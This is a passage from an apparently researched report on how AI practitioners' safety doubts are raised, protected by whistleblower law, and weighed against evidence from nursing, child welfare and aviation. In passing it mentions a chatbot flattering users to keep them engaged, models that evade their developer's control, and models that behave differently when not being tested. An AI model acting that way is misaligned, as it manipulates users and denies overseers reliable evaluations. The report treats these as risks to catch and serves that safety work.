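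Widder and colleagues found that concerns about a bug were easier to resolve than concerns about a whole product or the organisation's reason for existing. A tester's doubt about a chatbot's manner, such as its tendency to flatter users, could be either kind. The company will probably be glad to fix the flattery if it is an accident, but if it also brings users back every day, the tester is questioning something the company values.

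Money and immigration status affected what people felt able to do. One interviewee explained that Indian engineers on H-1B visas often have to find new work very quickly when a job ends or leave the United States. Another could afford to act because he had life insurance money from his father's death. A third raised a concern in the aid sector, and a director told him that the sector was small and his career there was pretty much over. A friendly workplace didn't always help, because some respondents found it harder to challenge a boss they liked.

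A forceful refusal sometimes worked. A developer who believed that a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he wasn't going to do it. Management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Elsewhere, when someone turned down a job on ethical grounds, the company hired someone else.

Developers may find it harder to give up a job now. In 2022, one of Widder and colleagues' interviewees still thought software development was exceptionally resilient to recession. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) quotes a company founder who thinks developers are more afraid that they won't find another job. It also reports a 2024 survey of 421 developers, more than half of whom had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Yet 74 per cent would build a feature that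 restricted certain human freedoms. Regretting a project is different from doubting that a system is safe, but these answers suggest that developers seldom stop work because of misgivings alone.

### How concerns disappear without retaliation

Profit and fear don't explain every ignored concern. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people between October 2025 and February 2026 who design, build or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. They worked in law enforcement, business, research and support for survivors, and most had a strong commitment to the cause. Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify four points at which a concern can be lost:

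| Point | Example from the interviews | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, someone involved in investigations had little to add. | A colleague from another field |
| Judging | An investigator who searches the dark web considered strict data protection a hindrance to the cause. | A written explanation of the trade-off, open to challenge |
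| Acting | A developer wanted to spend time with the future users of a risk tool, but their fellowship provided neither the resources nor the mandate. | Time, money and authority |
| Building it in | A model that took a broader view of who is vulnerable saw little use. | Someone responsible for following up |

Protection from retaliation would have solved none of these problems. Outside advice might have helped with the first, because the interviewees who questioned their own assumptions most readily had often worked in more than one setting. One of them had worked in both academia and law enforcement, and worried about biased training data that another interviewee dismissed as "noise".

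The interviews also describe cases where concerns changed a system. A team building a screening tool for workers decided not to collect photographs because the risk of harm was too great, although frontline practitioners supported the idea. A team member credited the "luxury of time" at a research institute. Another interviewee could refuse to share victims' data with the police because their unit had a mandate to protect those victims.

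Non-profit organisations have conflicts of interest too. One interviewee remarked that the customer of a non-profit project is the donor, not the beneficiary. The study is based on only 14 interviews, all about one field. It can show how concerns get lost but not how often, and staff at AI developers may have different experiences.

Practitioners who have no figures to support their concerns may be at a particular disadvantage. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, argues that common practices in AI ethics, such as model cards (short standard documents about a model), strengthen the authority of numbers and marginalise what people know from lived experience. Widder wants those who produce numbers to state clearly what the numbers can't show.

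### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the Act has two tiers of whistleblower protections.

The law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities or to someone in the company with power to investigate. SB 53 widens what counts as a violation by requiring large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and prohibiting materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A tester who reasonably believes that her company skipped a check its framework requires is therefore protected if she reports it.

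Only a "covered employee" has protection for reporting dangers that break no law. This means someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The scope of this definition is unclear, and LawAI thinks it could include everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team. The definition leaves out contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. According to a later analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections.

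The employee doesn't need proof, but she does need "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with certain weapons, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

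A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The text of the law on FindLaw includes these rules:

- The employee must believe in good faith that her information points to such a danger or to a violation of SB 53.
- The developer must update her every month on its investigation and on what it has done in response.
- Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except for anyone whom the report accuses.

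The difference between good faith and reasonable cause matters to someone who is unsure. LawAI points out that an employee who sincerely suspects a catastrophic danger, but lacks reasonable cause, may use the anonymous channel and still have no claim under this section if the company identifies and punishes her. She may also be easy to identify, since if only four people have seen the behaviour she describes, her manager has a one-in-four chance of guessing who she is.

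An employee who has reasonable cause gets substantial help in court. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief during the case, but the company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct. The state can fine the company at most $10,000 per violation, which LawAI considers too little to deter a large developer.

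The GPT-4o testers' remark would have met neither standard. A chatbot that flatters people may harm many of them, but separately, over weeks, and in ways that don't fit the law's three kinds of catastrophe. AIWI notes that OpenAI's current policy doesn't restrict which employees can use its anonymous channel for concerns under the law, which is more generous than the law requires.

### EU protection and the AI Act

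Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act has applied the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The directive protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and former staff as well as employees. LawAI observes that, unlike SB 53, it also covers family members, which matters when both members of a couple work in AI.

To be protected under the directive, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach the directive covers. She can report a reasonable suspicion of a breach that has happened or is very likely to happen. Organisations with at least 50 workers generally need an internal reporting channel, must acknowledge a report within seven days, and must give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. A person can also report directly to the authorities.

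These rules help more people than SB 53 does, but only if their doubts involve a possible breach. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a tester who suspects that her company's assessment left out a known danger may have something to report. She has no breach to report if she only feels that a model is slightly off.

### The proposed US law

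The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would create the first federal protection designed for AI workers. According to Senator Chuck Grassley's announcement, reproduced by Capitol Releases, the bill covers current and former employees, and those who suffer retaliation could get their jobs back and receive lost pay and compensation. Capitol Releases lists the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project and the Center for Democracy & Technology among the bill's supporters.

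The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues prefer this standard to California's threshold. They note that federal law has used the wording for decades to protect government employees, and that courts haven't required a catastrophe to meet it. People reporting a danger would need only a reasonable belief that it exists. The bill would also stop companies from using agreements signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration.

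Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025. WTFVote's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) shows that the Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and lists no vote. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment had the best chance of reaching a vote, and in August they were still urging Congress to improve the proposals. If Congress passes neither version before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again. The Democrats take over the majority that month, according to Dille's *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (2026).

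### Which doubts fall outside the law

The table applies the three sets of rules to three doubts, assuming that the employee has reasonable grounds for what she reports and takes it to a recipient the law recognises:

| Doubt | SB 53 | EU rules | Proposed US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This update feels slightly off." | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| "We skipped a check that our published safety framework requires." | Protection for any employee of a large developer | Protection if the omission may breach the AI Act or another law the directive covers | Protection if the omission may break federal law or creates a substantial and specific danger |
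| "This model could help a novice make a biological weapon." | Protection for covered employees | Protection if the developer may have failed in a duty, such as assessing systemic risks | Protection |

Someone with the first doubt might reach the second or third after a few days of tests. But she may need her colleagues' help to run them, which would reveal her doubt before any of these laws protects her.

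Legislators could close the gap by protecting anyone who raises a safety doubt in good faith. Employers would object that almost any dismissal could then lead to a lawsuit, since most people who test AI systems express unease at some point. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring employees to show first that their report contributed to the punishment. A narrower rule could protect people who raise doubts internally in good faith and keep the reasonable-belief standard for reports to the authorities. Employers would then hear more doubts early, without regulators having to sort through every hunch.

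### Lawyers, technical experts and unions

AIWI advises people to consult an independent lawyer before they escalate a high-stakes concern, even inside the company. A lawyer can check which protections apply, whether their contract puts their shares at risk, and how they can document the problem legally. The company's lawyers can't do this, because they have to act in the company's interest. AIWI can put people in touch with lawyers who work for free, and it offers grants towards legal defence.

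But a lawyer can't tell a tester whether a model is faulty. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets people with that kind of question consult independent experts anonymously on a secure platform, without revealing confidential information. They choose the experts together with the service. A GPT-4o tester could have asked whether user ratings would reveal that a chatbot had become too agreeable. An expert could have answered without knowing which company was involved, and perhaps suggested a blind comparison. The tester could then have proposed that test to her colleagues when she told them about her feeling.

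Unions could make speaking up less risky by raising a concern on behalf of many people. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees thought that managers would take an ultimatum more seriously if they might lose a large group of employees. Only one interviewee mentioned unionisation, though, and he had tried to organise alone. Unions can also bargain for the right to decline certain work. One respondent's company already had a rule that nobody had to work on software for military use.

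### What professional codes ask of an unsure member

Professional bodies give their members reasons to speak up that don't depend on an employer's priorities. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, is the most helpful to someone who is unsure. Its 2018 Code of Ethics obliges members to report any signs of system risks that might result in harm, so they don't have to wait for proof. If leaders fail to act, whistleblowing may be necessary. Because misguided reports can also do harm, the ACM asks members to assess the situation carefully before reporting. If nobody can reliably predict a machine learning system's future risks, the ACM says the system should be reassessed frequently as it evolves in use, or not be used at all.

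The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) requires members to promptly disclose factors that might endanger the public or the environment. It also prohibits them from retaliating against people who report violations of its code, including people they manage. BCS, the British professional body for computing, asks members to have due regard for public health, privacy, security and wellbeing, and not to claim competence they don't have. Being honest about competence means that an unsure tester says what she has noticed and what she can't explain, and that her manager doesn't dismiss a problem he isn't qualified to judge.

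None of these bodies can make an employer pause a launch or give someone their job back. They can discipline members, but they have little power over developers who haven't joined. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) describes codes as poorly suited to guiding software engineers, who usually have no specific education in ethics. It proposes making ethical deliberation part of development itself. A code can still be useful in that deliberation, because a tester who quotes it is appealing to a professional standard as well as to her own instincts.

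### Leaks, missing context and guarded colleagues

Outside advice also creates risks. Even a hypothetical question can reveal that a company has a model with a certain ability, and details of a biological risk could be dangerous to share. A nervous employee may also misjudge what is confidential and seriously damage her career, as OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety staff suggests. Supporters of outside advice can reply that lawyers have a professional duty of confidentiality, and that many technical questions can be discussed without revealing secrets. For questions that do involve secrets, a company could appoint independent experts in advance and give them secure access to the information. It would have to give up the power to dismiss them for advice it disliked, because otherwise they would be little more independent than its own staff.

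An outside adviser also lacks context. She may not know that another team has already tested for the problem, or that the older version has a security hole. That would be a strong reason not to let her stop a launch, but she only has to help the practitioner decide what to ask next. A colleague may then be able to answer the question by showing that the company has already done the test.

The effect on colleagues is harder to dismiss, because they may stop sharing half-formed worries if they think an offhand remark could end up in a regulator's file. Widder and colleagues' interviewees make clear that people in some workplaces are already guarded, so outside advice wouldn't always be the cause of their silence. An adviser can reduce this effect by asking only about the system's behaviour and leaving out who said what. That works for a technical question, but a retaliation claim may depend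 on who said what and when.

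## Do practitioners' doubts point to real risks?

All four views depend on practitioners' doubts carrying some information. If testers felt uneasy about sound systems as often as about faulty ones, an organisation might as well choose launches to review at random. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing how often people have doubts when something is wrong by how often they have them when nothing is. A ratio of 1 means that a doubt is no evidence of a problem. In the invented example of 100 launches, the assumed ratio was 5.

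The best evidence on how often practitioners' doubts point to real risks comes from child-welfare staff who worked with a faulty risk score, and from hospitals where nurses can call an emergency team on worry alone.

### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

Staff on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a call alleging abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses government records to estimate each child's chances of being placed in care outside the home and of being the subject of another call. Staff see one score from 1 to 20, the highest of these estimates for any child in the case. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

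For more than a year, the tool's database queries sometimes wrongly returned zeros instead of real values, so some scores were too high or too low, though usually not by much. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the tool should have shown and compared it with what the workers did. An experiment would have been unethical because it would have meant deliberately showing staff wrong scores about children in danger. After excluding cases in which the workers had no choice, such as those the law required the county to investigate, the researchers analysed 11,802 referrals.

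Workers overrode the mandatory label in 34 per cent of the cases that carried it, and in 43 per cent of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at noticing danger that the tool had underestimated. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. When a case should have had the mandatory label but its placement score was more than 12 points too low, workers investigated it as often as they investigated cases with the label.

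These signals are fairly weak compared with those in the invented example. Workers were about 1.3 times as likely to override a mistaken label as a label in general, and about twice as likely to investigate a middling score when it was too low. But they also had reasons other than doubt to depart from a score, such as a recent investigation of the same family, so the ratios probably understate how well they could tell a wrong score from a right one.

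The "correct" score is also only what the tool would have calculated without the fault, so it could still be wrong about a child. The investigations provide a partial check. Among investigated families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose risk the tool had understated, and for 15 per cent of the rest. In the social workers' judgement, then, the screening workers had sent the right families for investigation. There is no such check for the families they screened out, because those families were not investigated.

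De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the good results partly to the workers' access to other information. The workers could listen to the caller and open the records that the tool had misread. They had also learned the job before the tool was introduced, and staff who join later may not develop the same skill.

The workers corrected many individual scores but apparently didn't discover that the tool was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have noticed if the tool had displayed the values behind each score. A worker who disagrees with one score has reason to doubt the tool's result for one family. Somebody has to collect such disagreements, with the reasons for them, and look for a pattern before they can give reason to doubt the whole system.

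### When people override a sound system

Other research is less reassuring. De-Arteaga and colleagues review evidence of two opposite errors. One is automation bias, in which people follow a system's recommendation despite having information that should make them question it. Pilots in highly automated cockpits have missed problems because no automated cue flagged them, and clinicians who trust a mistaken recommendation may order an unnecessary, invasive test. Complex tasks and time pressure, both common before a launch, make over-reliance worse. Where automation bias is strong, a lack of doubts is poor evidence that a system is safe.

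Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system that is more accurate than people are. After seeing the system make a mistake, people may prefer human judgement even when the evidence clearly favours the algorithm. In some experiments, people overrode highly reliable predictions or knowingly gave up accuracy for some control over the output.

Overrides can also reflect prejudice. When judges in Kentucky received risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, they overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which contributed to a wider racial gap in detention. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable effect in Allegheny. They also report that, across the field, people with a decision tool often decide no better than people without one, and that people given a statistical model's predictions still tend to do worse than the model alone.

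Overriding an AI system becomes riskier as the system improves. Suppose that staff are 1.3 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the system is wrong 20 per cent of the time, about 25 per cent of the recommendations they override will be wrong. If it is wrong 2 per cent of the time, only about 2.6 per cent will be, and about 97 of every 100 overrides will replace a correct recommendation. AI systems have become far more accurate since 2020, so staff who override them as freely as before will do more harm.

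This is a good argument against letting the doubter's judgement replace the system's, but a weaker one against using doubts to decide what to review, because a tester who asks for a pause is only asking someone to check, whereas a judge who overrides a risk score makes the final decision.

Doubts may also come from unfamiliarity. Testers who have used one model for months could find its successor "off" simply because it is different. A blind comparison of the two wouldn't rule this out, because people can tell two models apart even if neither is dangerous. The company could add a third version that differs just as much in style but has already proved harmless in use. If the testers object to it as strongly as to the successor, they are probably reacting to novelty.

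### What makes nurses worry

Many hospitals have a rapid response team, which ward staff can call when a patient is getting worse. Most calls are made because a vital sign, such as heart rate or blood pressure, has crossed a set limit. In some hospitals, nurses can also call because they are worried. In *Medical Emergency Team*, Silva, Saraiva and colleagues (2016) studied a Portuguese hospital over two years and found that staff concern was the main reason for 31 per cent of 389 inpatient calls.

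In *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) reviewed 18 studies of what makes nurses worry about a patient. They sorted the signs nurses mentioned into ten groups. Some were physical, such as noisy breathing, clammy skin or new pain. Others would be hard to enter on a chart, such as a patient being quieter than usual or having a certain look in the eyes. In 11 of the studies, nurses described knowing that something was wrong without being able to say why. Seven studies reported that nurses were worried before the patient's vital signs got worse.

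Worry that nurses could not explain appeared only in studies that asked them about their experiences. In the five studies that analysed emergency calls, worry meant problems such as breathlessness, confusion or chest pain. Perhaps nurses had found a physical sign by the time they called, or whoever filled in the record expected one. An organisation that keeps only formal reports could likewise have no record of the unease that preceded them.

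Most of this research looked back at patients who had deteriorated. Nurses are likely to remember worrying about a patient who later collapsed and to forget worrying about patients who recovered, so the review can't show how often worry is mistaken. Douw and colleagues also considered it unclear whether patients do better in hospitals that accept worry as a reason to call. Ten years later, *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) found that the meaning of worry still isn't always clear, although hospitals often include it in their warning systems.

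### How often nurses are right

To count mistaken worries too, researchers have to record worry before anyone knows the outcome. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues did this on four wards at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota (*The fifth vital sign?*, 2019). Nurses scored their worry about every patient from 0 to 4 at the start of each shift and updated the score if it changed. A score of 2 or more meant the nurse believed the patient was deteriorating. The researchers collected scores for 31,159 patient-shifts.

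The nurses identified 492 possible deteriorations serious enough to review. These were cases with a score of 3 or 4, or a score of 2 if the nurse had asked for someone to come to the bedside. Three clinicians then examined the records without knowing the score, and at least two agreed with the nurse in 77 per cent of cases. They confirmed 79 per cent of the concerns of nurses with more than a year's experience and 68 per cent of those of newer nurses.

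Romero-Brufau and colleagues also checked how many patients went to intensive care within 24 hours. The likelihood ratio was about 18 for a score of 3 or 4, and about 40 for a score of 4, far higher than the 5 in the invented example. But the daily risk for patients in general was only 0.15 per cent, so even at the highest level of worry the risk was 5.8 per cent. The same worry can therefore look accurate or inaccurate depending on which outcome is counted.

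Some of those patients may have avoided intensive care because the nurse called for help in time. In other cases, her call may have led to the transfer that her worry appeared to predict. The 77 per cent figure also lacks a comparison, because the study doesn't report how often the reviewers would have found deterioration in patients nobody was worried about. And the nurses worked at a single hospital that selects its staff carefully. Even so, only a very large bias could fully explain a ratio of 18 to 1.

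### A warning system built from nurses' behaviour

A worried nurse checks a patient more often and writes more comments in the record, but colleagues rarely read these comments, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. A team led by Sarah Rossetti at Columbia University built a machine learning system, CONCERN, to use this behaviour. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the system analyses how often and when nurses assess each patient, and produces a new risk score every hour. The whole care team sees the score as green, yellow or red.

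Rossetti's team published a trial of CONCERN in April 2025. The trial ran for a year in 74 clinical units of two American health systems, according to *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* in Becker's Hospital Review. The researchers randomised groups of patients rather than individuals. Patient Safety Solutions reports 33,024 hospital stays with CONCERN and 27,869 with usual care.

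Patients whose care teams saw the scores had a 35.6 per cent lower risk of dying in hospital at any given time. The 95 per cent confidence interval in Liu's summary of the trial for doctors corresponds to a reduction of 22 to 47 per cent. Hospital stays were 11.2 per cent shorter according to the published summaries, although their adjusted ratio of 0.91 implies about 9 per cent.

The system probably couldn't have helped this much if nurses' extra attention had been random. But the trial compared CONCERN with usual care, so part of the benefit may have come from everyone seeing a clear hourly score, whatever it was based on. The trial also tested the combined behaviour of many nurses, so it can't show that a particular nurse's worry deserves a response.

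An AI company could try something similar by looking at what testers do as well as what they report. A tester who keeps repeating the same prompt, or stays with one conversation much longer than planned, may have noticed something before she can describe it. But she might behave differently if she knew that software was monitoring her. The company would also need many past launches with known outcomes to learn which behaviour matters, and collecting them would take longer than the months a hospital needs to collect enough patient cases.

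### Calls under Martha's Rule

Martha Mills died of sepsis in an English hospital in 2021, aged 13, after staff failed to respond to her family's concerns. A coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Under Martha's Rule, which the National Health Service began introducing in May 2024, patients, families and staff can ask a different team for an urgent review. Staff are meant to use this escalation path when they feel that colleagues aren't responding to their concerns.

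NHS England's *Martha's Rule* reports 16,160 calls between September 2024 and May 2026. About 31 per cent concerned acute deterioration, and 18 per cent led to a change in treatment for it. In 4 per cent, the patient moved to intensive care or another higher level of care, or saw a specialist. Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports more than 19,000 calls by the end of July 2026, including a record 1,678 that month.

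NHS England's *1000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) describes transfers like these as potentially life-saving, which is too strong for some of them. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) reports that about a third of the 574 transfers were to intensive care or high-dependency units, and another third were referrals to specialists or moves to specialist wards. No one has shown how many of these patients would have died without the call.

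The figures for staff are the most relevant to AI practitioners. By March 2026, 60 per cent of the 1,937 staff calls concerned acute deterioration, compared with 29 per cent of calls from families and 20 per cent of calls from patients. Training is one likely reason for the difference. Staff may also hesitate longer before bypassing a colleague, and call only when they are fairly sure.

Many of the calls identified patients whom the usual measurements had missed. Hospitals calculate an early warning score from signs such as heart rate and temperature, and a high score prompts a review. In 82 per cent of the calls about deterioration between June 2025 and May 2026, the score would not have prompted a review. Yet 14 per cent of those patients needed a transfer and 55 per cent needed another change in treatment. Somebody was worried about these patients despite their scores, much as the GPT-4o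 testers were worried about a model with good evaluations.

Calls were right more often when the score would also have prompted a review. In the figures to March 2026, reviewers changed nothing in 18 per cent of these deterioration calls, compared with 31 per cent of those where the score wouldn't have prompted one. NHS England warns against using these figures to compare ways of detecting deterioration. They cover only patients someone called about, so they don't show how many others deteriorated without anyone worrying.

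### The MERIT trial

Accurate worries don't guarantee better outcomes. The MERIT trial tested medical emergency teams, a type of rapid response team, in 23 Australian hospitals. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* describes its three phases: two months of data collection, four months of staff training in the intervention hospitals, and six months with the new teams operating. Control hospitals carried on as before. The main outcome combined unexpected deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned intensive care admissions.

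The medical emergency teams made no significant difference to the outcome measured across the 23 hospitals. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* suggests that the hospitals varied too much for a sample of 23 to detect a benefit, and that staff made too few emergency calls, only 8.7 per 1,000 admissions. The hospital in the surgical study had trained its staff for a year and had 5.6 times as many calls per 1,000 patients, and long-term mortality among its surgical patients fell.

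These explanations are plausible, but supporters of emergency teams could explain away almost any null result by saying there were too few calls. *The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome* describes mixed evidence from elsewhere. A randomised trial of a nurse-led outreach service found lower hospital mortality, but a Cochrane review that covered both that trial and MERIT found the evidence inconclusive. A later Dutch study found fewer serious events after hospitals across the country introduced rapid response systems.

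MERIT tested the whole process, from the nurse noticing something to the treatment that followed, so its null result doesn't show which step failed. Nurses may have been worried about the right patients but not called, or called and received help that made no difference. Similarly, even if the doubts of an AI company's testers were usually sound, its launches would be no safer if few testers spoke up or the review was poor.

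The trial is also a reason to expect only modest effects from Martha's Rule. English hospitals received 1,180 calls in March 2026 and have about 1.5 million admissions a month. That is fewer than one call per 1,000 admissions, less than a tenth of the rate in MERIT. A low rate is expected because Martha's Rule is a backup for existing teams, but so few calls can't greatly change national death rates even if every call is justified.

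### How many reviews find nothing

How common false alarms are depends heavily on what counts as a fault:

| Doubt or decision | What counts as a real problem | Reviews that found none |
|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic nurses' alerts (Romero-Brufau and colleagues) | At least two of three reviewers see deterioration | 23% |
| Staff calls under Martha's Rule (NHS England) | Acute deterioration | 40% |
| All calls under Martha's Rule (NHS England) | Any clinical problem that led to action | 56% |
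| Allegheny investigations after the tool's introduction (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | The county opens a case or links the call to an open one | 56% |
| All calls under Martha's Rule (NHS England) | Deterioration that needs a change in treatment | 82% |

Trained staff do better than the public under Martha's Rule, but the finding that 40 per cent of their calls did not concern deterioration probably makes their judgment look better than it is. Reviewers recommended no change in treatment in 42 per cent of all the calls that did concern deterioration. If staff calls followed the same pattern, only about a third led to a change in treatment for deterioration.

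Organisations could reasonably plan for between a quarter and four-fifths of reviews prompted by practitioners' doubts about AI to find nothing. This range is wide and comes from other professions, but even the top of the range is lower than the nine in ten in the invented example, where the policy was still worthwhile.

A review that finds no danger may still be useful. In another quarter of the calls under Martha's Rule, staff sorted out communication problems or plans for sending the patient home. That left 30 per cent of calls that led to neither a clinical change nor better communication. Similarly, a tester who wrongly thinks a model is dangerous might still uncover a missing test.

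However, reviewers have limited time, and the mix of calls has changed as Martha's Rule has become better known. *Martha's Rule Programme July 2025* (NHS England, 2025) reports that 41 per cent of calls up to that month concerned acute deterioration. Subtracting those figures from the totals up to May 2026 gives about 26 per cent for the following ten months. Monthly calls roughly doubled between the two periods, while those about deterioration rose by less than a third. More hospitals had joined by then, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that more reviews were needed to find each additional genuine case.

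In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an outreach nurse says publicity for the national scheme brought one hospital more calls about complaints and waiting times. The nurse's team had run a similar service for years, with five to ten calls a month, mostly from people who were truly worried about a patient's condition. The nurse wants other routes for complaints and concerns about waiting times, and support for the staff who take difficult calls.

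These figures don't show whether reviewers become less careful after many false alarms. The Mayo Clinic study is slightly reassuring. Its researchers expected physicians to be more sceptical than nurses, because physicians had experience of rushing to a bedside for nothing, but among the 380 deteriorations the panel confirmed, the physician had disagreed in 33 and the nurse in 32. However, these reviewers were reading records afterwards, and a doctor woken at night for the third time might be less patient.

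Even a moderate loss of attention would weaken the case for review. If tired reviewers in the invented example found a quarter of the real faults instead of half, the chance of a fault needed to justify a review would double to 20 per cent. A doubted launch, with a 21 per cent chance, would barely justify one.

The number of calls can also stay manageable. Seven hospital trusts tested Martha's Rule in their emergency departments between September 2025 and March 2026 and received a total of 69 calls. Healthcare Today reports that the trusts needed no extra clinical staff.

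### What carries over to AI launches

Romero-Brufau and colleagues write that people learn to recognise patterns reliably when they observe them repeatedly and with focus, and when feedback is quick and consistent. Nurses meet both conditions. The Mayo Clinic panel confirmed about one deterioration for every 82 patient-shifts, so a nurse with four patients would see one roughly every 20 shifts, or once a month. She would usually know within a day or two whether her worry was justified.

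A tester of AI models learns much more slowly. Someone who tested five major updates a year, the pace of GPT-4o, would meet a serious hidden fault every four years on average if one update in 20 had one, as in the invented example. If one update in 1,000 could lead to a catastrophe, she would meet such an update every 200 years on average. Her instinct for a catastrophe can't come from experience, and the company can't check it against past cases.

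The medical evidence therefore applies best to faults that are frequent and visible. A tester who reads thousands of replies can learn to recognize flattery, especially if colleagues later measure it and tell her the result. Doubts about rare catastrophes fit the evidence least well. Someone who has raised three such doubts without a disaster following may be a poor judge of danger, or may have been right about risks that later safeguards or luck averted. Neither the lack of a disaster nor the person's confidence is evidence of which is true.

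Nurses and hotline workers also have an independent view of the case. A nurse sees the patient as well as the chart, and an Allegheny worker could hear the caller and check the records. A clinician or caseworker who uses an AI tool is in a similar position, so the evidence applies fairly well to her doubts about individual recommendations. A developer who suspects that a model behaves differently when it isn't being tested has no independent view, because she has only the model's output and whatever she can measure inside it.

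Nurses also have a clearer baseline. They compare a patient with how that patient was yesterday, and with hundreds of others who had the same operation. A new model may have abilities that no earlier one had, which makes it harder to say what is normal for it. Companies could still borrow Douw and colleagues' method by collecting testers' remarks on past updates and sorting them into a list of signs. Signs such as "it agrees too quickly" and "it ignores half the question" would give a new tester words for something she might otherwise only feel.

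Companies could create some of the missing feedback. Suppose a company gave its testers 40 versions of a model, 20 of them with a fault engineers had deliberately added. If the testers had doubts about 10 of the faulty versions and 2 of the sound ones, their likelihood ratio would be 5. The estimate would be rough, since one more false alarm would lower it to 3.3 and one fewer would raise it to 10. Testers might also look harder than usual if they knew some versions were faulty. And the engineers could add only faults they had thought of, so the exercise would provide little evidence of how well testers notice unanticipated faults.

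## Do people pause when they are allowed to?

A tester's doubt can't affect a launch if she keeps it to herself. Under each of the four views, she should act on it, whether by stopping the launch, briefing the decision owner, adding a defeater or asking for advice. But permission may not be enough to get her to act, as Ford workers' rare use of the andon cord suggests.

### Pilots who land when they should go around

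In a go-around, a pilot abandons a landing, climbs away and usually tries again. Airlines generally require a go-around when an approach is unstable below a set height, often 1,000 feet. An approach is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too fast, off its path or sinking too quickly.

Crews rarely comply. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, say that about 3 per cent of unstable approaches end in a go-around. They estimate that going around could prevent about half of all accidents, although they call the analyses behind this figure somewhat subjective. If testers acted on their doubts as rarely as crews go around, the company in the invented example would catch about one faulty launch for every 2,700 launches, instead of one for every 80.

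Fear of punishment explains little of this. In an anonymous online survey of 2,340 pilots, the foundation's researchers sorted respondents into four groups by recent experience. In each group, at most 7 per cent thought their company reprimanded pilots for going around, while 43 to 50 per cent thought it reprimanded them for continuing an unstable approach. All four groups expected their company to support a go-around, with average ratings of about 5 out of 6.

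Pilots who had landed from an unstable approach rated their own experience as the biggest influence on them, followed by the crew's competence and coordination. Company pressure ranked near the bottom. These pilots had also judged the problem manageable, rating it an average of 2.4 on a six-point scale of how risky or unmanageable it had seemed, compared with 4.2 among pilots who had gone around.

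These averages come from pilots who had recently done both. The researchers chose at random which event each pilot should recall, so the two groups are unlikely to differ in temperament or skill. But the approaches that ended in go-arounds more often involved wind shear, poor visibility or a contaminated runway. Pilots may also remember an approach as more dangerous because they abandoned it.

Pilots who had gone around were also more likely to recall somebody prompting the crew to do so (56 per cent, compared with 13 per cent of those who had landed). Some of the prompts were probably a response to worse conditions, but a pilot who is busy trying to save a landing may need someone else to mention going around.

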